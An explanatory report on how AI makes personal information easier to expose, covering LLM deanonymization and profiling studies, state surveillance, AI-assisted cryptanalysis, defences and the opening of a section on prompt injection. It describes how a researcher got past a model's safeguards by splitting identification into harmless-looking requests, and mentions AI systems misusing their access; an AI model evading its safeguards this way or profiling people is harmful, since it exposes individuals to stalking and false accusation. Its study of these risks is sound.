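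The people a breach harms most may be those who had no say in how much the organisation spent on security. Murphy and Stone note that companies are rarely liable for all the harm a breach does to customers, so they have less reason to prevent breaches. After its breach, Equifax agreed to pay at least $380 million in compensation, or about $2.57 for each of the 148 million Americans whose records the attackers took.

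## How does AI make personal information easier to expose?

A great deal of personal information is public or for sale, unlike the records stolen from Equifax. Its main protection is practical obscurity, the effort it takes to find and combine the information. AI reduces this effort for both deanonymization and profiling. Deanonymization links an unnamed account or record to a real person. Profiling starts with a name and collects whatever an investigator can learn about that person.

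### Why older methods left most people alone

Researchers knew long before language models existed that a few ordinary facts can identify someone. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney showed that postcode, date of birth and sex together single out 87% of Americans. A hypothetical example shows how the share can be so high. If a postcode has 8,000 residents, with birth dates spread evenly over 80 years, there are 365 × 80 × 2 = 58,400 possible combinations of birth date and sex. The chance that no other resident shares a given person's combination is about 87%. Someone with unnamed medical records could therefore identify patients by matching all three facts against a voter list that includes names.

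In 2008 Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov similarly linked some of the film ratings that Netflix had published without its customers' names to public profiles on the film website IMDb. They needed a handful of films per person. Their method gave obscure films more weight, because millions of people like the same blockbusters. Another team later found that four records of where and when a person was were enough to identify 95% of the people in a set of mobile phone data.

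*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) explains why these results hardly affected people who wrote online under a pseudonym. The methods needed data already arranged in columns, such as film, rating and date, which forum comments lack. A skilled investigator could read the comments instead, but this took hours, so investigators did it only for valuable targets.

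### From forum comments to a name

Lermen and colleagues used language models to do the reading that a human investigator would otherwise do. In one test, they took 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for each person's account among about 89,000 on the forum Hacker News.

In the extraction step, a language model reads everything an account has posted and summarises what it reveals about the writer, such as their city, job, hobbies or illnesses. In a version for the discussion site Reddit, a smaller model first discards comments that reveal nothing new. It would keep someone's first comment in a forum about Portland, which suggests where they live, and drop a comment that only says "lol".

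To search, software converts each summary into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then compares the lists to narrow 89,000 accounts to the 100 most similar. The right account is often among them, but often not ranked first.

In the reasoning step, a cheap model picks the likeliest of the 100 candidates or rejects them all. If it picks one, a more capable model checks the match in detail. Two accounts that praise the same actor may belong to different people, but they are more likely to belong to the same person if both also mention the same rooftop fight and its neon lighting.

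The attacker has the model rate its confidence in each match and ignores any match below a chosen threshold. Raising the threshold leaves fewer guesses, but a larger share of them are correct. Researchers measure this trade-off with recall, the share of findable people whom the method correctly identifies, and precision, the share of its guesses that are correct.

| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
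|---|---|---|
| Older method, adapted from the Netflix study | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Extract and search only | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| All four stages | 54.2% | 45.1% |

Most of the gain in recall at 99% precision comes from the reasoning stage. Recall fell from 45.1% to 36.0% when the model used less reasoning effort. The paper's analysis of pool size reports only 33% recall for the same pool and precision, so the exact recall is less certain than the finding that it is far above 0.1%.

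A larger crowd offers less protection than one might expect. Lermen and colleagues fitted a line to recall at 90% precision for pools of different sizes. With N candidate accounts, recall in per cent is roughly

98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀(N).

Each tenfold increase in the number of accounts therefore reduces the attacker's success by only about nine percentage points. The formula gives 45% for a million accounts and 27% for 100 million, but both pools are much larger than any the researchers tested.

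In a simpler test, researchers gave an AI agent with web search a summary of each of 338 Hacker News accounts and asked it to identify the writer. The agent correctly identified 226 of them (67%) and named the wrong person 25 times, so 90% of the names it gave were correct. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

### The volunteers who had not been hiding

To be able to check the answers, the researchers chose Hacker News users whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages, then removed names, links and other direct identifiers before the test. But people who link the two accounts aren't trying to be anonymous, and have had no reason to avoid mentioning an employer or a home town. Lermen and colleagues accept that their recall figures are probably too high for people who do try to hide.

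In their other tests, people who revealed less were harder to identify. The agent identified only 9 of 36 people who had posted in a Reddit forum about software careers, where the comments were often too general to distinguish one programmer from another. In another test, the researchers split each Reddit user's posts about films into two profiles and tried to match them. At 90% precision, they matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned only one film in both profiles and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

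They also split accounts by date, leaving a year between the halves, and added other people's accounts to make a pool of 10,000. The models ranked proposed matches by comparing them two at a time. The full method matched about a third of the users at 99% precision. Two halves of one account are probably more alike than a person's official and secret accounts, so this test too may overstate how well the method works.

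The researchers argue that the error rate carries over to real attacks even if the recall does not, because a cautious attacker has no reason to make more wrong guesses about an ordinary account than about one in the study. That may be true of any single account, but an attacker's accusations could still be less reliable than the tests suggest, because in the main tests every person had a match to find.

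### Why rare matches produce false accusations

Suppose an employer searches 10,000 anonymous accounts to find which belong to its staff, and only 100 do. The method finds 45 of those and wrongly matches 0.5% of the other 9,900, or about 50 accounts. Roughly half of the employer's 95 or so matches are therefore false.

If 5,000 of the accounts had belonged to staff, the same method would have made 2,250 correct matches and 25 wrong ones, and almost 99% of the accusations would have been true. Lermen and colleagues give the general formula. Let π be the share of accounts that have a true match, T the share of those that the method matches correctly, M the share of those that it matches to the wrong person, and F the share of accounts without a match that it matches anyway. Then

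precision = πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)F).

In the example, π is 0.01, T is 0.45, F is 0.005 and M is assumed to be zero. When π is small, F matters far more than T, so making the method better at finding people does little to make an accusation trustworthy.

An attacker can reduce false matches by acting only on the most confident ones. Lermen and colleagues calculated that even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, their method would still find about 9% of those matches, and 90% of the matches it reported would be correct. That would require it to wrongly match no more than about one in a million accounts that have no match. They tested it on 5,000 such accounts, far too few to measure an error rate that low.

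The consequences of the false matches depend on who uses the method. A fraudster who sends a tailored message to the wrong person loses a few dollars, but an employer or police force that trusts the list could punish 50 people for what someone else wrote.

### Dossiers on named people

Profiling avoids part of this problem because the investigator already knows whom to look for. In December 2026, Paleka, Lermen and colleagues, a group that included several of the same researchers, published *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*. They built and tested an agent that writes a dossier on a person from sources that anyone can query online. It starts with a name and enough detail to tell the person from others with the same name. A Russian news report on the study, *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается* (Antipov, 2026), says the agent's sources included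 public registers, photographs and paid services that search data from past leaks.

About 140 volunteers agreed to let the agent investigate them, and 89 read their dossiers in full and answered questions. The average dossier had 12,800 words and 12 photographs and cost about $100. The volunteers' median estimate was that a person would need 30 hours to produce the same dossier, which would cost about $2,160 at the $72 an hour that the researchers paid professional investigators. Volunteers can only guess at an investigator's hours, so the direct comparison with professionals is better evidence.

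For that comparison, three private investigators and the agent tried to answer 88 questions about seven of the volunteers, on subjects such as family, relationships and where they lived. The investigators could use their usual tools, including paid databases and AI.

| Investigator | Average cost per person | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals, about four hours each | $284 | 55% |
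| AI agent, small budget | $16 | 55% |
| AI agent, larger budget | $70 | 78% |

The agent matched the professionals at about one-eighteenth of the cost and answered 15 questions that none of them could. But seven people is a small sample, and the rules kept the professionals from interviewing witnesses or visiting places, which they would do in a normal case. The experiment shows that the agent is better value for searching online, but it did not test getting information from people such as neighbours.

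Some of the findings came from combining details that looked harmless. Paleka and colleagues report that the agent worked out one volunteer's home address from a family email domain that abbreviated the street name and house number. Another volunteer's dossier included a timeline showing that two relationships overlapped, which revealed an affair the volunteer had thought well hidden. The agent also guessed the names of unlisted parts of websites and inferred where programmers lived from the time zones recorded with each change to their code.

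According to 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), a Chinese news article, 97% of the volunteers found at least one error in their dossiers. A detailed check of 20 dossiers found that about 3% of statements were false and another 2% couldn't be confirmed or ruled out. The 3% and 97% figures are compatible, because if each statement independently had a 3% chance of being false, a dossier with 115 statements would have a 97% chance of containing at least one false statement.

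In one dossier, the agent identified a family cat's Facebook account as belonging to the volunteer's sister. Another dossier wrongly accused a volunteer of exaggerating their achievements, which the volunteer thought could end a career. The volunteers or reviewers judged that 13% of the false statements could cause serious harm. Errors can be more dangerous when most of a long dossier is accurate, because a reader who has confirmed the first 20 facts may well believe the 21st without checking it.

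These prices also change which people are worth investigating. In the invented example of 1,000 targets, an attempt on one of the 900 poorest people brought in $50 on average. Nobody would spend $284 investigating one of them first, but a $16 investigation could pay for itself if the rest of the attack cost almost nothing. AI also helps attackers who aren't after money. A violent former partner looking for an address may have cared enough to search for 30 hours, but can now do the search without that time or skill.

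### Photographs, advertisements and conversations

The dossiers relied on what strangers can find online, but companies that make phone apps can often see more. According to Bot Mutiny's *Harvard Study Reveals AI Smartphone Privacy Leakage* (2026), Sarah Radway and colleagues built Priva-See to imitate what advertising firms could do with a language model, and 465 people installed it on their phones. It used their photographs, calendars, contacts and locations to infer traits such as health conditions and political beliefs. A language model can interpret a holiday photograph or a calendar entry for a clinic, whereas older ad tracking worked mainly with structured data such as purchases and web addresses.

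Priva-See was often right and sometimes wrong. It also drew conclusions about the participants' friends and relatives, who had installed nothing.

The advertisements people see can reveal personal information about them, because advertising systems choose ads to suit each viewer. The ADM+S research centre reports that researchers used language models to analyse more than 435,000 Facebook advertisements shown to 891 Australians. The researchers inferred personal traits without any browsing history, even from short sessions, at less than 0.5% of the cost of human analysis.

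People also give AI assistants personal information directly. In a survey by the comparison service Comparis, 70% of AI users said they had entered personal data, according to the Swiss columnist Vogt (2026) in *Vogt am Freitag*. Four in ten people in Switzerland did not trust AI providers to meet data protection standards. People often use services they distrust, a pattern called the privacy paradox, though they may simply find the services useful enough to accept the risk.

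A person who asks an assistant about a rash, a debt and a failing marriage puts information in one account that an investigator would otherwise have to collect from many places. Many assistants also keep information from one conversation to the next. The audit *FORGETMENOT* (2026) began with nine candidate services that had this long-term memory, including ChatGPT, Gemini and the companion app Replika. Meta AI and Perplexity dropped the feature during the study. Anyone who gets into the account or the provider's systems could read the stored conversations, and an outsider may also be able to hijack an assistant that has access to them.

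Removing names from conversations may not be enough to make them safe to publish. Anthropic released transcripts of interviews that an AI system had conducted with 125 scientists about their work, after deleting some identifying details. Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on the transcripts of 33 scientists who had described past research, and it named 11 of them. With no published answers to check against, the researchers checked the names by hand and judged nine correct. Scientists are unusually easy to identify this way because their research is usually published under their names.

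### What governments can do with purchased data

A government can combine online traces with records that private individuals cannot get and with data it buys. Phone apps, shops and advertising firms collect information about people's movements and purchases, and data brokers sell it in bulk. Ball (2026), in *We’re sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, describes how American federal agencies legally buy such datasets. If someone has even once used an anonymous X account to log in to a delivery service, a broker may be able to link the account to their home address.

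Ball, who helped report Edward Snowden's disclosures about the US National Security Agency in 2013, argues that the agency could collect far more than it could analyse. Asked to justify spending billions of dollars on the collection programme, it could point only to one $8,500 donation to the Somali terrorist group al-Shabab. Language models could remove the limit on analysis by reading what analysts had no time to read. In Ball's most alarming scenario, which is hypothetical, the authorities identify protesters before they reach the street. He says that all the technology for this exists.

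At $100 each, AI dossiers on a million people would cost $100 million, which a large state could afford. If each dossier took a human investigator 30 hours, the same work would occupy about 15,000 investigators for a year.

*Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published by the campaign group Privacy International in November 2026, concludes that intelligence agencies appear to use AI to make sense of large amounts of public and private data. Their systems can probably map relationships, predict movements and pick out targets. These conclusions are uncertain because the agencies disclose little about their work, so Privacy International had to infer them from leaked documents, procurement notices and officials' public statements.

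The evidence about border policing is firmer. In early 2025, news organisations reported that the US government was using AI to review foreign students' social media accounts and revoke visas. If few of the students have done what the government is looking for, even an accurate system may flag mostly students who have not, which is known as the base-rate problem.

Systems that track people across combined records may also be getting easier to build. *Kierston & KierstonBench* (2026) describes a simulation of Allentown, Pennsylvania, that tests how well AI agents can identify and track people across many kinds of records. AI wrote and tested much of the code, and the project took at most about three and a half months. Its developers are nearly certain that governments could build something similar on a much larger scale. They released the code, which could help people build surveillance systems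 but also lets critics test sellers' claims about such systems.

### Can combining public facts invade privacy?

The individual facts in these cases need not be secret, but courts have often held that people can lose privacy when someone puts such facts together. In Charles Medico's case in 1989, the US Supreme Court found a difference between scattered public records and a single summary of them.

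The Court of Justice of the European Union reached a similar conclusion in 2014. A Spanish man had complained that a search for his name led to a 1998 newspaper notice about his debts. The court ordered Google to remove the notice from those results, because a search engine can interfere with someone's privacy by gathering information about them even when every source is public. The order did not cover the newspaper's own page. Removing a search result protects privacy less now than it did in 2014, because an AI agent can search the newspaper's archive itself.

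American judges have developed a related idea about police surveillance, called the mosaic theory. It holds that collecting many observations can count as a search, which the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts, even if no single observation would. For example, anyone may see a man drive past, but a record of everywhere he drives for a month shows his doctor, his church and his lover. The difficulty is deciding how many observations add up to a search. That is harder to decide when an AI agent compiles a dossier in an afternoon, because there is no long period of watching.

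These doctrines also leave large gaps. The Medico ruling and the Fourth Amendment restrain the government, but not a private investigator or a stalker. Ball thinks an American administration could at least argue in court that existing law allows mass surveillance using purchased data. Privacy International found that even when the British government regulates AI, it exempts the intelligence agencies from many of the rules. The Decoder's *AI can link fake online names to real identities in minutes* connects the deanonymization research with a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over the company's opposition to AI-powered mass surveillance. A supplier's refusal protects people less than a law would, because the customer can look for another supplier.

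### Defences and their limits

Risky Bulletin's *LLMs can deanonymize internet users based on their comments* quotes a post by Daniel Paleka, one of the researchers behind both ETH Zurich studies: "Privacy online is fundamentally at odds with intelligence getting cheaper". He may be right, but cheap AI can also help people hide, and some defences don't involve AI.

Websites can limit how many pages a visitor may download, detect automated copying and stop offering their data in bulk. These measures make it harder to search a whole platform for a match. They do less to stop an agent that investigates one person and reads a few dozen pages, as a curious human would. They also can't protect posts that somebody has already copied. Lermen and colleagues got the Reddit comments they used from an archive that anyone could download.

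AI companies can train their models to refuse requests to expose personal information. Of the volunteers in the profiling study, 42% thought assistants should usually refuse to profile people and 14% thought they should usually help. Refusals probably stop some casual snooping. In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, a case study from October 2026, researchers asked ChatGPT to help profile, track and unmask individuals. ChatGPT sometimes explained the method in detail but declined to write the program, which would hardly hinder someone who can program.

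The separate steps of deanonymization, such as summarising a person's comments, finding similar texts and comparing two profiles, look like ordinary requests. The researcher Tianshi Li had earlier got past a model's safeguards by splitting the job of identifying interviewed scientists into such requests. Lermen and colleagues therefore doubt that providers can block deanonymization. Providers also have no control over open-weight models running on other people's computers. Paleka and colleagues nevertheless want companies to test new models for intrusive profiling before release, as they already do for hacking.

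Organisations that publish data have more formal ways to protect privacy, but these suit tables better than prose. Sweeney's k-anonymity requires every record to match at least k − 1 others in the columns that could identify someone. If k is 5, a publisher might replace exact birth dates with decades so that every combination of decade, district and sex covers at least five people. Differential privacy adds random noise to statistics so that the results would be almost the same with or without any one person's data. A publisher can't use either method to decide how to handle a paragraph in which a patient describes her illness, job and village.

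Language models can rewrite such a paragraph to hide its author. In the simplest version, a model guesses who wrote a text, lists the clues it used, and then removes or blurs them. Robin Staab and colleagues showed in 2025 that models can anonymize text in roughly this way while keeping it useful. Rewriting might be a nearly complete defence against identification by writing style, since a model can easily change someone's sentence length and favourite words. But Lermen and colleagues relied mainly on the subjects people wrote about and much less on their style.

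Hiding identifying details requires changing the content of a post, which may defeat the purpose of posting. A nurse who asks how to manage her diabetes on night shifts in a small town can leave out the town, but she can't get useful advice without mentioning the diabetes and the night shifts. Researchers have found that rewritten texts still contain identifying clues. People also have to rewrite consistently, because each new post adds another clue and one careless comment can reveal what the others hid. Rewriting new posts also doesn't remove the clues in older posts under the same name.

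Planting false information seems to work badly, though only one volunteer in the profiling study tried it. The volunteer thanked an invented girlfriend in a research paper, changed a birth year and home town on social media, and altered an internship's dates on LinkedIn. The agent compared the sources and reported that its target was deliberately obscuring information, but only slightly. Only the invented girlfriend had any effect, making the agent spend about 5% more of its budget, according to 爱范儿.

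Deleting old accounts and sharing less seems more promising, since Reddit users who had mentioned fewer films were much harder to match. But nobody controls everything that others publish about them. One volunteer was surprised that the agent had linked her to her father, because neither had mentioned the connection publicly. Sharing less would also prevent people who speak anonymously for good reasons, such as dissidents and victims of abuse, from saying much of what they want to say.

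An organization can avoid some of these problems by trying to identify people in its own data before releasing it. The European Union's Digital Markets Act requires the largest search companies to share anonymized search data with competitors, and *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset* (2026) describes an attempt to identify people in one such dataset. For three weeks, the testers acted as an intruder who knew how the company had anonymized the data, could write programs and had current language models. Some attacks started with a real person and used clues such as region, language and an unusual interest or illness to look for that person's searches, while others started with a search record and looked for the person behind it.

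Tests like this are more realistic than checking that the names are gone, and a company whose data fails can still withhold it. But passing only shows that the data can withstand the models available that month. Once the company releases the data, it can't take it back when better models appear.

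## Can data that is safe today be exposed by later advances?

Software makers can patch a flaw after they discover it, but nobody can add protection to data that someone else has already copied. If a thief copied an encrypted file in 2020, the owner can encrypt the original more strongly in 2026, but the thief's copy still has only its 2020 protection. Forum comments in an archive and anonymized datasets on a stranger's disk have the same problem, because whoever holds a copy can try any method invented later.

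Later exposure matters more the longer the information stays sensitive. A payment card number becomes worthless when the card expires, but a diagnosis of an inherited disease can stay sensitive throughout the patient's life and their children's lives.

### Harvest now, decrypt later

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Many systems combine two kinds of encryption, and *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) explains how this works for a file. The sender encrypts the file with AES, a symmetric cipher, so the recipient needs the same secret key to read it. To deliver that key safely, the sender encrypts it with RSA, a public-key method. Anyone can encrypt a message with the recipient's public key, but only the recipient's private key can decrypt it. An attacker who copies the encrypted file and key can't read them yet. If the attacker later breaks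 the RSA encryption, they can recover the AES key and read the file, even if AES has not weakened.

Security specialists call this strategy "harvest now, decrypt later". *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a notice from the US National Security Agency warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information for this purpose. The strategy suits governments better than ordinary criminals because it requires access to other people's traffic, years of storage and an interest in old secrets.

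Until recently, the main worry was quantum computers, which could break the two common public-key methods, RSA and elliptic curve cryptography. Today's machines are too small and error-prone to do this, according to Physics World's *New findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers*. But estimates of what an attack would need are falling. *A Cryptography Engineer's Perspective on Quantum Computing Timelines* (Valsorda, 2026) describes a Google paper in which a suitable machine could break a standard elliptic curve key in minutes. The start-up Oratomic calculated that a slower attack might need as few as 10,000 physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer.

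The mathematician Michele Mosca devised a simple test of whether an organisation will change its encryption in time. Let x be the number of years the data must stay secret, y the number of years needed to change the encryption, and z the number of years until someone can break the current encryption. Some data will be exposed if

x + y > z.

Suppose each of a hospital's records must stay secret for 10 years, replacing the encryption takes 5 years, and attackers will be able to break the old encryption in year 20. The hospital sends its last record under the old encryption in year 5, and that record stops being sensitive in year 15, five years before attackers can read it. If an advance lets attackers break the encryption in year 12 instead, an eavesdropper who kept a copy can read the record during the last three years in which it should be secret.

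| Record sent in | Must stay secret until | Years exposed if the break comes in year 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | Year 10 | 0 |
| Year 2 | Year 12 | 0 |
| Year 3 | Year 13 | 1 |
| Year 4 | Year 14 | 2 |
| Year 5 | Year 15 | 3 |

The hospital could have avoided this by finishing the change in two years instead of five. But if the early break comes as a surprise in year 12, the hospital learns of its mistake seven to ten years after making it. If records must stay secret for 15 years, even an immediate change would be too late to protect those it has just sent.

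Nobody knows z, and planning by its average can mislead. Suppose the break is equally likely to come at any time between year 8 and year 28. A hospital that needs 15 years then faces a 35% chance that the break comes before year 15, even though the average is year 18. Valsorda similarly argues that people responsible for users' security should ask whether they are sure that no quantum computer capable of such a break will exist in 2030, even if they think it unlikely.

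### What AI did to cryptography in 2026

To expose stored data, an attacker needs a practical break, meaning a method that works on the key sizes people use at an affordable price. A theoretical result can show that a problem is easier than mathematicians believed without providing such a method.

RSA's security depends on how hard it is to factor a large number into the two prime numbers that were multiplied to produce it. Researchers test this difficulty by trying to factor published challenge numbers. The record stood at 829 bits from 2020 until September 2026, when Eric Lu factored an 862-bit number with the help of an AI coding agent. *New RSA number factored* estimates that an 862-bit key is about as strong as a 74-bit symmetric key. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number 16 days later. Weis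 used Claude to adapt existing software to graphics processors (GPUs). According to Eisele, the run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years of computing, equivalent to roughly 1,100 GPUs running at once.

These were practical breaks, but only of short keys. The monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) attributes them to faster engineering and not to new mathematics. The amount of work that the best published method for ordinary computers needs to factor a large number N grows roughly in proportion to

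exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)).

By this formula, a 1024-bit key takes about 30 times as much work as the 896-bit number, so the same processors would need about ten months. A 2048-bit key, the usual size today, takes about 35 billion times as much work as the 896-bit number, so a million such processors would need about a million years.

Some old systems still use 1024-bit RSA keys. In November, AI agents from Google DeepMind, working with cryptographers, found cheaper ways to attack these keys, according to *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026). Recordings of old encrypted traffic may be at greater risk than the systems still running. Keys of this size were common in the 2000s, when many websites used one RSA key to set up all their visitors' encrypted connections. Factoring such a key today would let an attacker decrypt every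 recorded connection that was set up with it.

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, which proves who sent a message but does not hide its contents. It was a candidate for a US standard meant to resist quantum computers and had withstood two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher who was not an expert in the field, found a much better attack in 60 hours for about $100,000. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack reduced the expected work from 2^64 operations to 2^38, a 67-million-fold reduction. Attacks on larger versions remained impractical, but restoring the intended security would have meant doubling the key size, and small keys were much of HAWK's appeal. Its designers withdrew it the day after Anthropic published the attack.

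The attack affected no deployed system. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) describes HAWK as experimental, and the attack does not work on the other candidates. Even if HAWK had been in wide use, breaking it would have let attackers forge signatures but would not have revealed any stored data.

In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green is concerned that the attack only combined well-known tools, though more thoroughly than anyone had before. Public-key cryptography rests on a handful of mathematical problems, and he thinks too few people have studied even the older ones, such as RSA, for anyone to be certain that no better attacks exist. He expects symmetric ciphers to hold up better, because their designers made them messy and hard to untangle. Anthropic also improved an attack on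 AES, a symmetric cipher, but only on a version with 7 of the usual 10 rounds of scrambling. That attack requires the victim to encrypt 2^105 messages of the attacker's choice, which is impossible in practice.

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October is a purely theoretical result. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula can be true. For a formula with n yes-or-no variables, exhaustive search tries all 2^n combinations of answers. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that the hypothesis held that, for some constant c above zero, every method takes at least 2^(cn) steps. OpenAI's AI disproved it by finding a method whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of n. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model had independently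 found such an algorithm on 16 October, with no human input.

Neither discovery helps anyone read an encrypted file. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated how large a formula must be before OpenAI's algorithm does anything other than exhaustive search. Even the faster of its two versions needs a formula with at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, while the observable universe contains only about 2^266 atoms. The method also gives nothing new for many other hard problems, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. A theoretical speed-up may matter little in practice. The factoring formula above also grows more slowly than an exponential in the length of the RSA key, yet 2048-bit keys remain unbroken.

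The result weakens one reason for trusting encryption, which is that experts have searched for an attack for decades without finding one. Researchers had relied on the hypothesis since 1999.

In a more worrying joint statement with OpenAI in December, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies are withholding their methods, so outsiders can't tell how close the findings are to a practical break. They did not name the affected systems, but Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and had been briefed, told people to "assume anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography".

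Government officials said in a joint statement that recent AI advances did not pose an "immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography, according to EconoTimes' *NSA Urges National Security Systems to Shift to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026). This is less reassuring for people whose traffic an adversary has already recorded, because the adversary can wait for a better attack. The companies also say that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, so a recording's age does not protect it.

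### Changing the encryption in time

Post-quantum cryptography can protect new data by relying on mathematical problems that quantum computers are not known to solve efficiently. The US standards agency NIST has standardized ML-KEM for delivering keys and ML-DSA for signatures. According to Anthropic and OpenAI, the newly found weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

The deadlines for switching to quantum-resistant encryption are getting earlier. NIST planned to discourage RSA from 2030 and disallow it from 2035, but in spring 2026 two Google security engineers set 2029 as their deadline. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency told operators of national security systems on 2 December to speed up, ahead of a deadline on 1 January 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected their changeover to take several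 more years but now plan to finish in the first half of 2027. Such a rushed migration is expensive, which is some evidence that they take the danger seriously.

Valsorda thinks the change is going well enough for key exchange, the step in which two computers agree on a secret key. This step matters most for recorded traffic. He wants programs to warn users whenever a connection lacks the new protection, because it is hard to be sure that every secret sent over it will stop mattering within three years. Signatures are further behind, partly because the new ones are much larger and don't fit easily into existing formats. He had heard of no progress in replacing the keys built into some security hardware.

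The new encryption could also fail one day. In November, Anthropic shared a quantum algorithm for attacking certain problems about module lattices, the mathematical structures behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, found that using the algorithm against the current standards would take vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which were already far out of reach. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, agrees that it does not break lattice-based cryptography. But the algorithm shows that longer keys would add much less security against quantum computers than researchers had thought, and CIRG expects others to improve the algorithm soon.

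CIRG still recommends switching immediately, because a quantum computer could break the old methods far more easily. It also encourages hybrids, which combine methods based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break them all. Before the lattice results, Valsorda argued that hybrid signatures would waste time, but he considered hybrid key exchange reasonably easy. A hybrid is therefore a fairly easy precaution for data that an adversary may be storing, though a strong enough AI system might find weaknesses in all its parts.

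Switching to post-quantum encryption does not protect data an attacker has already copied. Eisele's tutorial shows how to switch a program from RSA to ML-KEM and then open a file from the previous week with its original RSA key. An attacker who copied that file and later worked out the key could open it too.

### Text, photographs and datasets already released

As tools improve, readers can work out more from published information than they could when its owner decided to share it, even though there is no encryption to break. Someone who posted a photograph of a street party in 2008 may have checked that the caption named nobody. Software can now compare the faces with other photographs to identify people, and a language model may recognise the street from a shop sign.

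In Mosca's inequality, y is the time needed to replace vulnerable protection. It has no limit here, because the publisher can never replace the copies that other people hold. The data is therefore safe only if it stops being sensitive before someone develops a way to extract the information. Publishers also have no way to calculate how long a patient's description of her illness will remain anonymous, whereas cryptographers can at least estimate how much computing it would take to break a 2048-bit key with known methods.

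People in a dataset can become identifiable even if AI doesn't improve, because someone else may publish information that links the records to them. Public IMDb profiles, for example, made it possible to identify some people in Netflix's film ratings data. A company that tests its data in 2026 can't account for a register that a city will put online in 2029.

Attacks on Anthropic's interviews with scientists show how the effort needed to identify people can fall. Tianshi Li identified 6 of 24 scientists (25%) by splitting the job into harmless-looking requests. Lermen and colleagues later had a similar success rate, 27%, without that workaround.

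Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, whether data counts as anonymous depends on the means that someone is reasonably likely to use to identify a person, given the cost, the time required, current technology and technological developments. A dataset can therefore be anonymous when a hospital releases it and become personal data later, as identification tools improve. The law may then impose duties on the people who hold copies, but the hospital may not know who they are.

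Later advances can also undermine consent. A patient who agreed in 2015 to the release of an interview without her name accepted the risk as researchers understood it then. She could not have weighed the chance that a program costing a few dollars would identify her a decade later. Withdrawing her consent may stop the hospital from using the interview again, but it won't erase copies that strangers have already made. Researchers could tell future volunteers that removing names protects them only for an unknown period. This would be more honest, but it would probably discourage people with the most to lose from volunteering.

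Differential privacy, which adds random noise to statistics, is an important exception. Its guarantee is a mathematically proven limit on how much the published results can reveal about any one person, and it holds regardless of the attacker's computing power or what other data appears later. But the guarantee covers only the noisy statistics, not interviews or photographs. It also weakens as the publisher releases more results about the same people, and too much noise makes the results useless.

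Lermen and colleagues note that earlier research found withholding ordinary anonymized datasets to be generally the only effective defence. They think people should now reconsider releasing text as well, though they acknowledge that this text is what makes online communities valuable.

### Collecting less and deleting sooner

An organisation can limit how much data others obtain in future by keeping records for less time, although it can't delete copies they already hold. If a clinic collects 10,000 records a year and keeps each for ten years, it holds 100,000 at any time, and a thief who copies the database gets all of them. If it keeps each for two years, the thief gets 20,000. The shorter period protects the other 80,000 records from that theft and from any methods the thief might later have used on them.

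Deleting records does much less against an eavesdropper who records data as it travels, and who already has a copy by the time the clinic deletes the record. Collecting less data helps in both cases, because nobody can later decrypt or re-identify data that was never collected. For example, a website that has to check visitors' ages can record that someone is over 18 without keeping a scan of their passport.

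Deletion also has to cover backups and partners' copies. Some organisations "delete" encrypted data by destroying the key, which works only while the encryption remains unbroken. If someone has copied the data along with an RSA-encrypted copy of its key, a later break of RSA would let them read the data.

Keeping less data has real drawbacks. Doctors may need a patient's history from 20 years ago, and medical researchers often find new uses for old records. If data is too valuable to destroy, its holder can let researchers analyse it on the holder's own computers without downloading it. The holder can then tighten the rules or end access when better models appear, which is the closest equivalent to patching software. Researchers still take their results away, so the holder has to check that the results don't identify anyone.

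## What new weak points do AI systems bring with them?

Organisations that hold sensitive data now let AI systems work with it, for example to answer customers' emails or change their own software. An attacker who wants the data may not need to break encryption or find a flaw in the database, because the AI system already has access. The attacker can try to take control of the system or steal its model weights. Even without an attacker, the system can misuse its access or write faulty code.

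### Why prompt injection has no complete fix

Databases once had a problem much like prompt injection, and programmers found a complete fix. Suppose a shop's website looks up orders by taking the name a visitor types and inserting it into a database command. A visitor who types carefully chosen text instead of a name can end that command early and add another, and the database will run both. The fix is called a parameterised query. The program sends the command with a blank for the name, and supplies the name only after the database has interpreted the command. The database can then only treat whatever the visitor typed as a name to look up.

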